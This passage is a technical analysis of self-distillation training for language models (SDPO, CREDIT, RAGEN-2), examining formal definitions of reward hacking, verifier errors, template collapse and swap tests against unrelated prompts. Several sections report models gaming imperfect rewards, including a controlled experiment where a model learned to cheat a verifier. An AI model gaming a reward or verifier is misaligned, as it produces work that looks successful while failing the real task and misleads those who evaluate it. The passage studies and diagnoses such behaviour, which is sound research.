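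Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training produces such a pair, for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q), and it falls while p rises when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p} \geq 0$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. Suppose acceptance goes from 50% to 60%. If the wrong share of accepted responses goes from 10% to 30%, correct responses fall from 45% to 42%, which is reward hacking. If the wrong share only doubles to 20%, correct responses rise to 48%. So a growing share of bad responses isn't enough.

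This definition doesn't carry over directly to self-distillation, because it assumes one fixed reward. In SDPO, both the student and the slowly updated teacher change, so the same response can earn different rewards at different points in training. Applying the definition would require freezing a single scoring model and using it to score both versions.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive and propose another in *Correlated Proxies*. Under their definition, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, then drops to 45% while the proxy keeps rising. The drop counts as hacking under the definition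 by Skalse and colleagues but not under the newer one, because the model is still well above its starting accuracy.

### Whether the reward tracks correct answers

The reward is a usable proxy for solving the prompt only if correct responses tend to earn more of it than incorrect ones. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the correct answer as feedback, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.92, and SDPO training worked well. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the AUC was 0.505. Five training methods that used this reward reached 24% to 34%, while GRPO reached 64%.

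The two experiments differ in model, task and feedback, and the mathematics score compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one, which SDPO doesn't do. The biology result may also depend heavily on the final letter, which the self-teacher can match against the feedback without following the reasoning. Still, the premise seems much more likely to hold for the biology questions than for the competition problems. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, a score with no relation to correctness isn't a proxy, so the failure on AIME would come from a useless signal rather than from a model exploiting a useful one.

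*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that worked solutions made teachers of three sizes better at solving problems and recovering from errors, but didn't reliably make them better at recognising errors or make their token-level supervision more sensitive to correctness. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), students could improve without the correct reference, and on several mathematics benchmarks a solution to a different problem helped more than the correct one. Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward tracks success on the prompt. Testing whether it does requires comparing reward with correctness directly on each kind of task.

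### How much credit generic text gets

Shen and colleagues show the raw reward and S side by side for responses to several coding problems. Stock phrases often have a high reward and a low S. This pattern establishes generic likelihood but not generic credit, because the routine step in the table above has the same pattern and gets no credit under unrelated prompts. Shen and colleagues also chose the examples themselves, and they normalised the values, so the displays don't show the size of the credit in nats.

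*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates style tokens in mathematics solutions, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, from numerals, operators and other mathematical symbols. The average absolute reward was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on mathematical ones. Style tokens get a lot of the signal, but an absolute value doesn't show whether training makes them more or less likely. Style tokens are also not quite the same as generic tokens, since an equals sign counts as mathematical but is likely in almost any solution.

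Some of these pushes are downward. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) found strongly negative rewards on tokens that mark deliberation and positive rewards on tokens that cut the reasoning short. Pan and colleagues also observe that a teacher shown a solution tends to use short, assertive phrasing and hedges less. So self-distillation seems to favour the wording of someone who already knows the answer and to penalise other all-purpose phrases.

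*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) also offers evidence of well-placed credit. Its self-teacher learned only whether a response was right or wrong, yet its signal concentrated on a small set of tokens. In one example, these included the faulty step of an argument. This evidence neither rules out generic credit nor measures it. A direct test would compare the signed credit given to the same tokens under the real prompt and under unrelated ones.

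### Whether generic text is useless

This is probably the weakest premise as a general claim. Import lines, answer tags and correct letters are generic but necessary. Even a stock opening might help if it leads the model to plan before coding. When Shen and colleagues subtracted a larger share of the generic baseline, coding scores fell. This may be because some of what they removed was useful, but a weaker training signal could also explain the drop.

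The premise is more plausible for some kinds of text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that long answers to mathematics and science questions contain formatting habits and redundant self-checks that have little to do with the final result, and that teaching a model to imitate them can dilute credit for the steps that matter. But a self-check is redundant only if the work before it was right, which may still be uncertain when the model writes the check.

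One could test a phrase by forcing the model to write it, letting the model finish the response many times, and comparing its success rate with that of runs that continue freely from the same point. This would estimate the ideal token reward described earlier. If the model succeeds 40% of the time with or without the phrase, the phrase deserves no credit, however much it receives. Testing every token this way would take far too much compute, but testing a few dozen common phrases is feasible. Only the phrases that receive generic credit need testing, because the premise only has to hold for them.

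### From biased credit to a worse model

Even if a reward gives useless phrases too much credit, the model may not get worse. Self-distillation raises a phrase's probability only to the self-teacher's level, so the model might add a sentence to the start of each answer and still solve as many problems. Models trained against a language-model judge have come to give all-purpose answers, but a judge's score doesn't limit a phrase's probability in this way.

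Useless credit could also take up part of each update and slow down learning. If a model reaches 60% with the biased reward and would have reached 65% without the bias, the bias has lowered its score by five percentage points, but this isn't reward hacking under either formal definition. So showing that a correction improves scores is not enough to establish the fourth premise.

The scores that Shen and colleagues report for SDPO don't meet the threshold set by Laidlaw and colleagues. SDPO beat the starting model in all ten comparisons on science and tool use. Its lowest score was on biology with OLMo, where it rose from 19.1% to 42.0%. But these are the best scores from each run, so they wouldn't show a later decline. Pan and colleagues did see unstable training and sharp drops in task reward with SDPO on reasoning problems. They attribute this to the emphasis on style tokens, and responses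 became shorter, so it isn't clear that generic phrases were taking over.

The training record isn't enough to settle this without an independent measure of correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, responses and verifier scores looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. For self-distillation, one would need to use separate test problems during training to track the reward from a frozen scorer, the share of correct responses, and the amount of text with generic credit. If the reward and the amount of such text rose while correctness fell, that would fit the fourth premise, though something else might have caused the fall in correctness.

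A controlled comparison would help to rule that out. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. One verifier checked the original labels, and the other checked the answer after renaming the trains. With the first verifier, a gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the second it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the cheating. A similar experiment on generic credit would have to report the number of correct responses as well as the gap, because a growing gap doesn't by itself mean that the model found fewer real rules than before.

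## Testing a response against unrelated prompts

In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Researchers often check whether the system needs the premise at all. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69.0% of one large test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that this was partly due to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, such as putting "nobody" or "never" into contradictions. Baselines of this kind are still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

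The swap test applies the same idea to a training signal, but replaces the prompt instead of removing it. Removing the prompt would also remove the instructions and layout that all prompts in a task share. Swapping in another prompt from the same batch changes the problem but leaves the instructions and layout mostly the same.

### The procedure

In the version that Shen and colleagues use, the test runs as follows:

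1. The training program takes a response that the model has already written, together with its feedback.
2. It draws another prompt at random from the same batch of 32 problems.
3. It puts that prompt where the real one stood in the self-teacher's context. The feedback and the response stay as they were.
4. The self-teacher computes the probability of each token of the response again, without generating anything new.
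5. The program subtracts the new log-probability from the one under the real prompt. With several unrelated prompts, it first averages their log-probabilities. The result is an estimate of S.

This tests whether a token's likelihood holds up when the prompt is swapped. To test whether its credit does too, the student has to score the response under the unrelated prompt without the feedback, which takes one more pass. The extra pass matters because a token with a high S can still earn the same credit on every prompt, like the topic word in the earlier table. Shen and colleagues run only the likelihood test, and the training penalty they build on it doesn't use the student's pass either.

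Shen and colleagues also draw only one unrelated prompt per response in their main runs. When they increased the number from one to 16, the standard deviation of S fell from 1.10 to 0.97. If the draws are independent and nothing else differs between those runs, the choice of prompt accounts for about a quarter of the variance with a single draw. That is an error of roughly 0.5 nats on a typical token, while the average S at the start of training was only about 0.18. They argue that such errors average out over many training steps, which seems right, but a single unrelated prompt is not enough to classify an individual token.

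### Token maps for coding problems

Shen and colleagues map raw reward and S side by side. In the binary-string problem, the mistaken "median" gets credit under raw reward but loses it under S, while the words "swap" and "contiguous" keep their credit.

In another problem, the task is to compute the sum of the K-th powers of all subarray sums, modulo a prime. A subarray is a run of neighbouring elements in a list. S is high on "sum", "power", "modulo" and "K". It is low on "dynamic programming" and "sliding window", two standard techniques attempted in the response that don't fit the problem. As with "median", the low values depend on the self-teacher detecting the bad fit.

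A third asks for positive integers x and y with x³ − y³ = N. The response uses the factorisation

$$x^3 - y^3 = (x - y)(x^2 + xy + y^2)$$

which leaves a quadratic equation to solve for each possible value of x − y. Here S is high on "identity", "difference", "cubes" and "quadratic", and low on general connecting words. This is perhaps the most encouraging of the maps, because several of the highlighted words belong to the solution and not just to the question.

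In other maps the highlighted words mostly describe the problem's setting. For a task about people who wear numbered bibs and stare at one another, S is high on "people", "bib" and "staring". A response that only restated the question would be highlighted in the same way. Shen and colleagues normalised the values in these selected examples. If that normalisation subtracts an average, as GRPO's does, a token in the "negative" colour may merely have a below-average S. They also show the sum-of-powers problem at an earlier checkpoint, after 20 training steps, where S is weaker and less concentrated. They suggest that the signal sharpens during training, but one problem at two checkpoints is weak evidence for that. A stronger test would take a random sample of responses, label their tokens as useful or useless without looking at S, and then check how well S separates the two groups.

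### Scoring every response against every prompt

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to whole pieces of reasoning and tracks the result through training. Most of its models are trained with reinforcement learning to act over several turns, for example by pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before each action, the model writes some reasoning, Z. The prompt, X, is everything in its context at that moment. The model sees no feedback during the test, so the test measures likelihood rather than credit.

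The method rests on a standard identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning, which measures how varied it is across all prompts. H(Z | X) measures how varied it is among attempts at the same prompt. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, which measures how much you can infer about the prompt from the reasoning.

A model might have four equally likely texts for each of eight equally common prompts. If no two prompts share a text, there are 32 texts in all, so H(Z) is ln 32 = 3.47, H(Z | X) is ln 4 = 1.39 and the mutual information is ln 8 = 2.08. If the model uses the same four texts for all eight prompts, H(Z | X) is still 1.39, but the mutual information is zero. Researchers often monitor H(Z | X) as a sign of healthy training, but it is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues call the second case *template collapse*, in which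 reasoning varies between attempts but doesn't depend on the prompt.

The mutual information can't be computed exactly for long texts, so it is estimated by computing how likely each reasoning text in a batch is under each of the batch's P prompts. The simplest summary is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that are most likely under their own prompt. If the prompt makes no difference, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for the eight prompts in the standard training batch.

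Retrieval accuracy ignores the size of the gap. A 200-token template with one detail copied from the prompt will usually match the right prompt, although the other 199 tokens would fit any of them. A second summary measures the gap itself:

$$\log p(Z \mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)$$

This differs from S in how it averages. Wang and colleagues average the probabilities and then take the logarithm, while Shen and colleagues average the logarithms. Suppose a token has a 40% chance under the real prompt, and 10% and 0.1% under two unrelated ones. Averaging the logarithms gives an S of 3.69, while averaging the two unrelated prompts' probabilities first gives 2.07. Shen and colleagues prove that S is never the smaller of the two values, so it tends to make tokens look more specific to the prompt.

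The gap in *RAGEN-2* also can't exceed ln P, or 2.08 for eight prompts, because the average includes the real prompt. Wang and colleagues then divide the gap by the length of the text, so when texts are near this limit, shorter reasoning gets a higher value per token.

### Does dependence on the prompt track performance?

In training without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. The measures that divide by length fell too, even though the reasoning got shorter, so the decline isn't an artefact of that division. This is good evidence that the swap can reveal a change that entropy doesn't.

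Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different training settings. Their best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. Correlations that close to zero mainly suggest that entropy carries little information about success, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it points in the wrong direction. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and some of these runs differed in how strongly they applied the paper's own remedy, which tends to raise both mutual information and task success.

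Their comparison of ways to select training prompts in Sokoban contains clear exceptions:

| Prompts kept for training | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those holding 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% |

The most successful run in this table had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the least successful had the highest. A model can evidently produce reasoning that matches its prompt and still play badly. It can also play fairly well when its written reasoning contains little about the prompt, perhaps because its actions depend only partly on that text.

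Wang and colleagues treat shrinking reasoning as another sign of template collapse, and report that reasoning shrank in eight settings. One was a Sokoban run that used their remedy. SDPO's responses also became much shorter while its scores improved, so length alone is a poor sign of collapse.

### A cause that needs no faulty reward

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* for prompt-ignoring text is quite different from the one Shen and colleagues give. It doesn't require the reward to favour such text at all. As with GRPO, the update from the reward is weak when all attempts at a prompt score about the same. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its size:

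$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2 \mid x\right]}$$

Here g is the average update from the reward on prompt x, Var(R | x) is the variance of the reward among attempts, and s is the direction in the model's weights that makes an attempt more likely. The usual training objective also contains regularisation terms, which don't depend on the reward: a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, and a bonus for entropy. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the update from the reward grew with the variance, while the update from regularisation stayed flat. They argue that on prompts with little variance, regularisation outweighs the reward and makes the model's responses to different prompts more alike.

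This is plausible for the entropy bonus. By the identity above, mutual information falls whenever the variety of responses to each prompt grows by more than the variety of responses overall, and the bonus acts only on the former. It is less plausible for the KL penalty, because an appendix to the same paper proves that a model close to its original version has similar mutual information. A strong penalty should therefore preserve whatever dependence on the prompt the original model had.

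The experiments support the role of reward variance better than that of regularisation. Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, and the mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73. In another comparison, training on the prompts with the least variance instead of the most cut retrieval accuracy from 89% to 47% and raised entropy from 1.47 to 5.31, as one would expect if the entropy bonus had dominated training. A run with both regularisation terms switched off would test this explanation more directly.

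If this account is right, text that ignores its prompt is not enough to show reward hacking. In template collapse, generic text spreads because the reward is too weak to prevent it, whereas in the mechanism that Shen and colleagues describe, it spreads because the self-teacher gives it credit. A likelihood test gives the same result in both cases, and only a test of credit could distinguish them. The *RAGEN-2* mechanism may also matter less for SDPO, which still gets a signal from the feedback when every attempt at a prompt has the same score.

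### Training on prompts with informative rewards

As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* selects prompts by reward variance, without measuring whether the reasoning is generic. At each step, the program ranks the prompts by variance, keeps the smallest set that holds a chosen share of the total, usually 90%, and skips the rest. For eight prompts with variances of 6, 5, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 14. The first three hold 13 of it, so the program keeps only those three.

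With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, this filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. Two mathematics tasks were already above 92% and barely changed. The average across tasks rose for every algorithm and model in the comparison, but success did not rise on every task. With GRPO, for example, it fell from 70.9% to 67.9% in FrozenLake. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to prompts that all have similar reward variance, which makes filtering discard data more or less at random.

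How much filtering helps is uncertain. Across the Sokoban comparisons with eight prompts per batch, the same model scored between 13% and 17% without filtering and between 24% and 38% with it. With 32 prompts and four attempts at each, the model reached 24.2% without filtering, and filtering added only 3.2 points. Filtering may therefore help partly by making up for having few different prompts in a batch.

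A higher success rate also doesn't always mean that responses depend more on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure dropped from 0.83 to 0.20.

### What can mislead the test

The most basic difficulty with this procedure is that the program scores each token given the earlier part of the response, which usually reveals the real problem. Shen and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. Once a response contains "x³ − y³ = N", the factorisation is a natural continuation under any prompt. The decisive step may then have an S near zero, while the copied equation before it has a high one.

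This distorts the division of credit among tokens but not the total. The values of S over a whole response add up exactly to

$$\sum_t S_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x', z)\right]$$

which compares the likelihood of the complete response under the real prompt and under unrelated ones. The swap test is therefore more trustworthy for whole responses than for single tokens, and its token values probably favour the first mention of anything specific to the problem.

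In *RAGEN-2* the same difficulty can have the opposite effect. From the second turn on, the prompt includes the model's earlier reasoning and actions, and the program swaps these along with the problem. New reasoning may then match its own context because it repeats phrases from the previous turn, even if it has little to do with the current state of the game. Wang and colleagues also compute versions of their measures from the first turn only, which avoid this problem.

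Feedback can reveal the problem as well. In the coding experiments, the self-teacher's context may contain a correct program from the same batch. For the problem about rectangles, that program defines a function named "separateSquares", so the self-teacher can predict this name under any prompt. It can also copy the algorithm's main steps, which then look generic even though the problem requires them. Measuring credit instead of likelihood doesn't help, because the program in the feedback also raises the probability of these steps under the unrelated prompt. The reasoning in science responses is less affected, because feedback such as "Correct answer: B" reveals almost nothing about the question. The same value of S can therefore mean different things in different tasks. This limit too follows from the procedure, and Shen and colleagues don't discuss it.

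They concede that the method needs enough variety in the batch. If a share d of the "unrelated" prompts are near-duplicates of the real one, S shrinks to about (1 − d) times its proper value. With one near-duplicate in four, a token that should have an S of 2.0 gets 1.5 on average. With a single draw per response, as in their main runs, it gets 2.0 three times out of four and about zero the rest of the time. Retrieval accuracy drops more abruptly. If two prompts in a batch are identical, the program can only pick one at random, even when the reasoning fits both perfectly. Two Sokoban grids that differ by one square may well require the same plan, so a failed match there doesn't always indicate a template.

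Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that pairing an unrelated prompt with the original feedback may give the self-teacher an input unlike anything in its training. In a tool-use example, the context might contain a request for a weather forecast, then feedback that the model should have called the random-axolotl function, then a response about axolotls. The self-teacher may follow the feedback and ignore the prompt, which would make specific tokens look generic. Or all its predictions may become less certain, which would make generic tokens look specific. They leave a systematic study of how to choose unrelated prompts to future work. The tests in *RAGEN-2* avoid this conflict because they put no feedback in the context.

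One could measure the effect with a small set of stock phrases. The self-teacher would score each phrase under an unrelated prompt twice, first with the original feedback and then with the feedback that belongs to the unrelated prompt. If the phrases lose probability only with the original feedback, the drop comes from the mismatch between feedback and prompt, not from any real dependence on the prompt. Experiments that give the teacher an unrelated solution can't replace this test because they change the feedback and keep the prompt.

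## Penalising responses that remain likely under unrelated prompts

CREDIT builds the swap test into training. Shen and colleagues keep SDPO's feedback and self-teacher and change only the reward. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. As in SDPO, the student writes a response y to each prompt x, feedback z arrives, and the self-teacher scores the response with the feedback in view.
2. The program repeats the scoring with C unrelated prompts, as in the swap test.
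3. From these scores, it computes a reward for every candidate token v at each position, including tokens the student didn't write.
4. It updates the student as in SDPO, with the new reward in place of the old one.

The reward in step 3 is

$$R_t(v) = r_t(v) - \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x'_k, y_{<t}, z)$$

where r is the self-distillation reward. The sum divided by C is an estimate of the generic baseline G, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to subtract. The main runs used C = 1 and λ = 0.1. Each unrelated prompt costs one more pass through the self-teacher.

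In terms of the earlier split, R equals S + (1 − λ)G minus the student's log-probability. Because λ is 0.1, 90% of the generic baseline G stays in the reward. The token maps in the previous section show S alone, with all of G removed, so they make the correction look much stronger than it was in training.

### The reward for a whole response

Adding up the rewards of the tokens in a response shows which responses the penalty favours. Assume posterior compatibility, and a self-teacher with the same weights as the student. The self-distillation rewards then add up to the PMI between response and feedback, and the self-teacher's log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response:

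$$\sum_t R_t = \mathrm{PMI}(y; z \mid x) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x', z)\right]$$

By Bayes' rule, the last log-probability splits into the response's log-probability under x′ without the feedback and the change that the feedback makes:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x', z) = \log \pi(y \mid x') + \mathrm{PMI}(y; z \mid x')$$

Substituting this gives

$$\sum_t R_t = \mathrm{PMI}(y; z \mid x) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\mathrm{PMI}(y; z \mid x')\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x')\right]$$

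The middle term penalises generic credit. It is large when the response would also have made the feedback likely under other prompts. The last term is the response's surprisal (its negative log-probability) under an unrelated prompt. It is never negative, and it is large for text that the model would be very unlikely to write for another problem. Shen and colleagues call this last term an anti-genericity bonus.

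The bonus appears because CREDIT skips the student's pass under the unrelated prompt x′. Subtracting the full self-distillation reward under x′, including the student's term, would leave only the two PMI terms and would penalise generic credit. CREDIT penalises generic likelihood instead. Shen and colleagues describe the result as slightly more aggressive against boilerplate.

In an invented example, boilerplate and a specific answer both raise the feedback's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 under the real prompt, but they differ greatly under an unrelated one. There, the boilerplate has a probability of 0.30 and still doubles the feedback's probability, while the specific answer has a probability of 0.0001 and leaves the feedback's probability unchanged.

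| | Boilerplate | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| PMI under the real prompt | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| PMI under the unrelated prompt | 0.69 | 0 |
| Surprisal under the unrelated prompt | 1.20 | 9.21 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 0.69 − 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.74 | 0.69 − 0 + 0.92 = 1.61 |

SDPO would give both responses 0.69. CREDIT puts 0.87 between them, and 0.80 of that comes from surprisal.

Other numbers would give similar results. PMI under the unrelated prompt can't exceed −log P(z | x′), so if the feedback has a 40% chance under that prompt, the middle term can subtract at most 0.09. Surprisal has no such limit and grows with length, so a 300-token response with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token would get a bonus of 30.

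### The distribution that training aims for

The update doesn't maximise these totals, which rank whole responses. Like SDPO, CREDIT works on each position separately, so its effect depends on the next-token distribution it pushes the student towards.

Write T(v | x, z) for the self-teacher's probability of token v, leaving out the earlier part of the response, which stays fixed. With one unrelated prompt, the loss at a position is

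$$L = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log T(v \mid x, z) + \lambda \log T(v \mid x', z)\right]$$

Now define a distribution q by

$$q(v) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{T(v \mid x, z)}{T(v \mid x', z)^{\lambda}}$$

where N is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The loss then equals KL(π_θ ‖ q) − log N. Since N doesn't depend on the student, the loss is smallest when the student matches q. SDPO's target is T(v | x, z) itself. CREDIT divides this by the token's probability under the unrelated prompt, raised to the power λ. If the unrelated prompt varies, the geometric mean of these probabilities takes its place.

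This derivation holds for the KL divergence used in the coding runs, but the formula is only a guide for the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in the science and tool-use runs.

Suppose "import" and "swap" compete for the next position in a response about a binary string. The probabilities are again invented, and all other tokens are treated as a single token.

| Token | Self-teacher, real prompt | Self-teacher, unrelated prompt | Target with λ = 0.1 | Target with λ = 0.5 |
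|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| "swap" | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Other tokens | 0.1 | 0.397 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.1, making a token ten times less likely under the unrelated prompt multiplies its weight by only 1.26, and "import" is still the most likely token. At λ = 0.5, the factor is 3.16, and "swap" becomes the most likely. If the program needed its import line at this position, the stronger penalty would usually remove it.

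### Why this baseline changes what the model learns

Reinforcement learning often uses a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO, to make updates less noisy. A baseline b that is the same for every candidate token at a position has no effect on the expected update, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = 0$$

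In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this fact to rewrite the self-distillation update. At each position, they add the KL divergence between student and self-teacher to every token's reward. The rewards then average to zero under the student, and the gradient is unchanged.

CREDIT's baseline has a different value for each token, so it doesn't cancel, but only the differences between tokens matter. Log-probabilities are negative, so subtracting a share of them raises every reward. In the example with λ = 0.1, the reward rises by 0.05 for "import", 0.58 for "swap" and 0.09 for the rest. CREDIT penalises "import" only by raising its reward less than that of "swap".

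The same reasoning shows what happens when no token at a position is specific to the prompt. The two self-teacher distributions are then equal, and the target is T raised to the power 1 − λ and rescaled. This is a flatter version of SDPO's target. A split of 90 to 10 becomes 88 to 12 at λ = 0.1 and 75 to 25 at λ = 0.5. In general, one can rewrite the loss as

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, T_x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, T_{x'}) - \lambda H(\pi_\theta)$$

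where T with subscript x or x′ is the self-teacher's distribution under that prompt, and H is the entropy of the student's next-token distribution. CREDIT therefore pulls the student towards the self-teacher under the real prompt, pushes it away from the self-teacher under the unrelated one, and adds an entropy bonus.

A comparison between CREDIT and SDPO changes two things at once, so part of any improvement could come from the entropy bonus. A useful control would subtract λ times the self-teacher's log-probability under the real prompt, which would flatten the target without comparing prompts. Shen and colleagues don't include such a run.

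### Subtracting likelihood or subtracting credit

The table below uses the five made-up tokens from the earlier discussion of generic likelihood and generic credit to show what CREDIT loses by skipping the student's pass. It assumes λ = 0.1 and a single alternative to each token.

| Token | Generic credit? | SDPO's target | CREDIT's target | Target after full subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | No | 90% | 88% | 90% |
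| A stock phrase | Yes | 40% | 41% | 36% |
| A word from the problem's topic | Yes | 40% | 50% | 38% |
| A routine step the model tends to forget here | No | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| A step that only this problem needs | No | 40% | 51% | 40% |

The full subtraction lowers the target only for the tokens with generic credit, the stock phrase and the topic word. CREDIT raises the topic word almost as much as the step the problem needs and leaves the stock phrase about where it was.

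The stock phrase goes unpenalised because its only alternative is just as generic. If it had sixty equally likely alternatives instead of one, CREDIT would lower its target to 32%, but only because of the flattening, which would lower the target just as far for a useful word with the same probabilities. CREDIT therefore penalises generic text mainly where a more specific alternative competes for the same position, as "swap" does with "import".

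This follows from the formulas, and real responses may contain many such positions. Training with the full subtraction would show how much the difference matters. It would need one more pass per unrelated prompt, which should add only modestly to training time because most of that time goes into generating responses. Shen and colleagues derive this version but don't report training with it.

### Whether the bonus could reward irrelevant or longer text

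The surprisal bonus looks dangerous when summed over a whole response, because every additional token can add surprisal, whereas padding can raise PMI with the feedback only up to a ceiling. At λ = 0.1, a hundred random words with a surprisal of 10 nats each would add 100 to the total, so a method that maximised this total could score very well by writing nonsense.

The position-by-position update largely prevents this. A token receives no credit for the surprisal of later text, so tokens that make a response longer earn no extra credit for doing so. Hübotter and colleagues also tried an SDPO update that accounts for each token's effect on later positions, and found no measurable gains. Such an update would be riskier in CREDIT because it would reward tokens that lead to long stretches of unusual text.

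CREDIT could still affect length where a response might end, because it shifts probability between the end marker and tokens that continue the text. If the end marker has a 90% chance under both prompts, its target probability falls to 88% at λ = 0.1, which slightly favours continuing. If the end marker is much less likely under the unrelated prompt, its target probability rises instead. In the coding runs, CREDIT's responses were shorter than SDPO's, so any tendency to lengthen responses was evidently weak.

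The program also limits irrelevant tokens by computing rewards only for the self-teacher's 20 or 100 most likely tokens under the real prompt. Among those tokens, a larger λ can favour unlikely ones. Suppose a token has a 0.1% chance under the real prompt and a 0.0001% chance under the unrelated one. At λ = 0.1, its weight before rescaling is 0.004, compared with 0.63 for "import" in the earlier example. At λ = 0.5, its weight is 1.0 and that of "import" is 0.77, so a token with a 0.1% chance under the real prompt outweighs one with a 60% chance. This distortion may partly explain why coding scores fell at larger values of λ.

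A more realistic worry is that CREDIT favours text that is specific to the prompt but useless, such as a restatement of the problem, over an equally plausible generic opening. Another is that the self-teacher fails to notice a wrong step, a problem that calls for comparing right and wrong answers instead of comparing prompts.

### What the Jensen bound guarantees

Averaging logarithms tends to overstate how specific a token is to its prompt. Proposition 3 in the paper by Shen and colleagues expresses this as a bound on the program's estimate of S. On average over randomly drawn prompts,

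$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{S}_t(v)\right] \ge \log T(v \mid x, z) - \log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[T(v \mid x', z)\right]$$

The right-hand side compares the token's probability under the real prompt with its average probability under random prompts. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The proof holds for any number of unrelated prompts and doesn't need posterior compatibility.

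The bound guarantees that a token much likelier under the real prompt than under prompts in general gets a high S on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a generic token gets a low one. The earlier token that is likely under nine out of ten unrelated prompts has an S of 0.90, even though the right-hand side is only 0.11, which correctly marks the token as generic. With one draw per response, the estimate of S is zero nine times out of ten and 8.99 the other time.

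Suppressing shortcuts requires the missing guarantee. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the surprisal bonus and the token maps. The training results are better evidence than either. Neither the bonus nor the maps are a strong substitute for the guarantee, because the bonus is part of a total that the update doesn't maximise, and the maps are selected examples.

### An earlier penalty on bland replies

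Penalising text for being likely in general predates self-distillation. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to models that replied to chat messages. These models chose the reply with the highest probability given the message, and "I don't know" is a fairly likely reply to almost anything. In a model trained on film subtitles, four stock replies made up 32% of all outputs.

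Li and colleagues subtracted a share of the reply's general log-probability. With x for the message and y for the reply, their rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)\right\}$$

When λ is 1, this selects the reply with the highest PMI with the message. CREDIT's reward, without the student's term, has the same form:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x', y_{<t}, z)\right]$$

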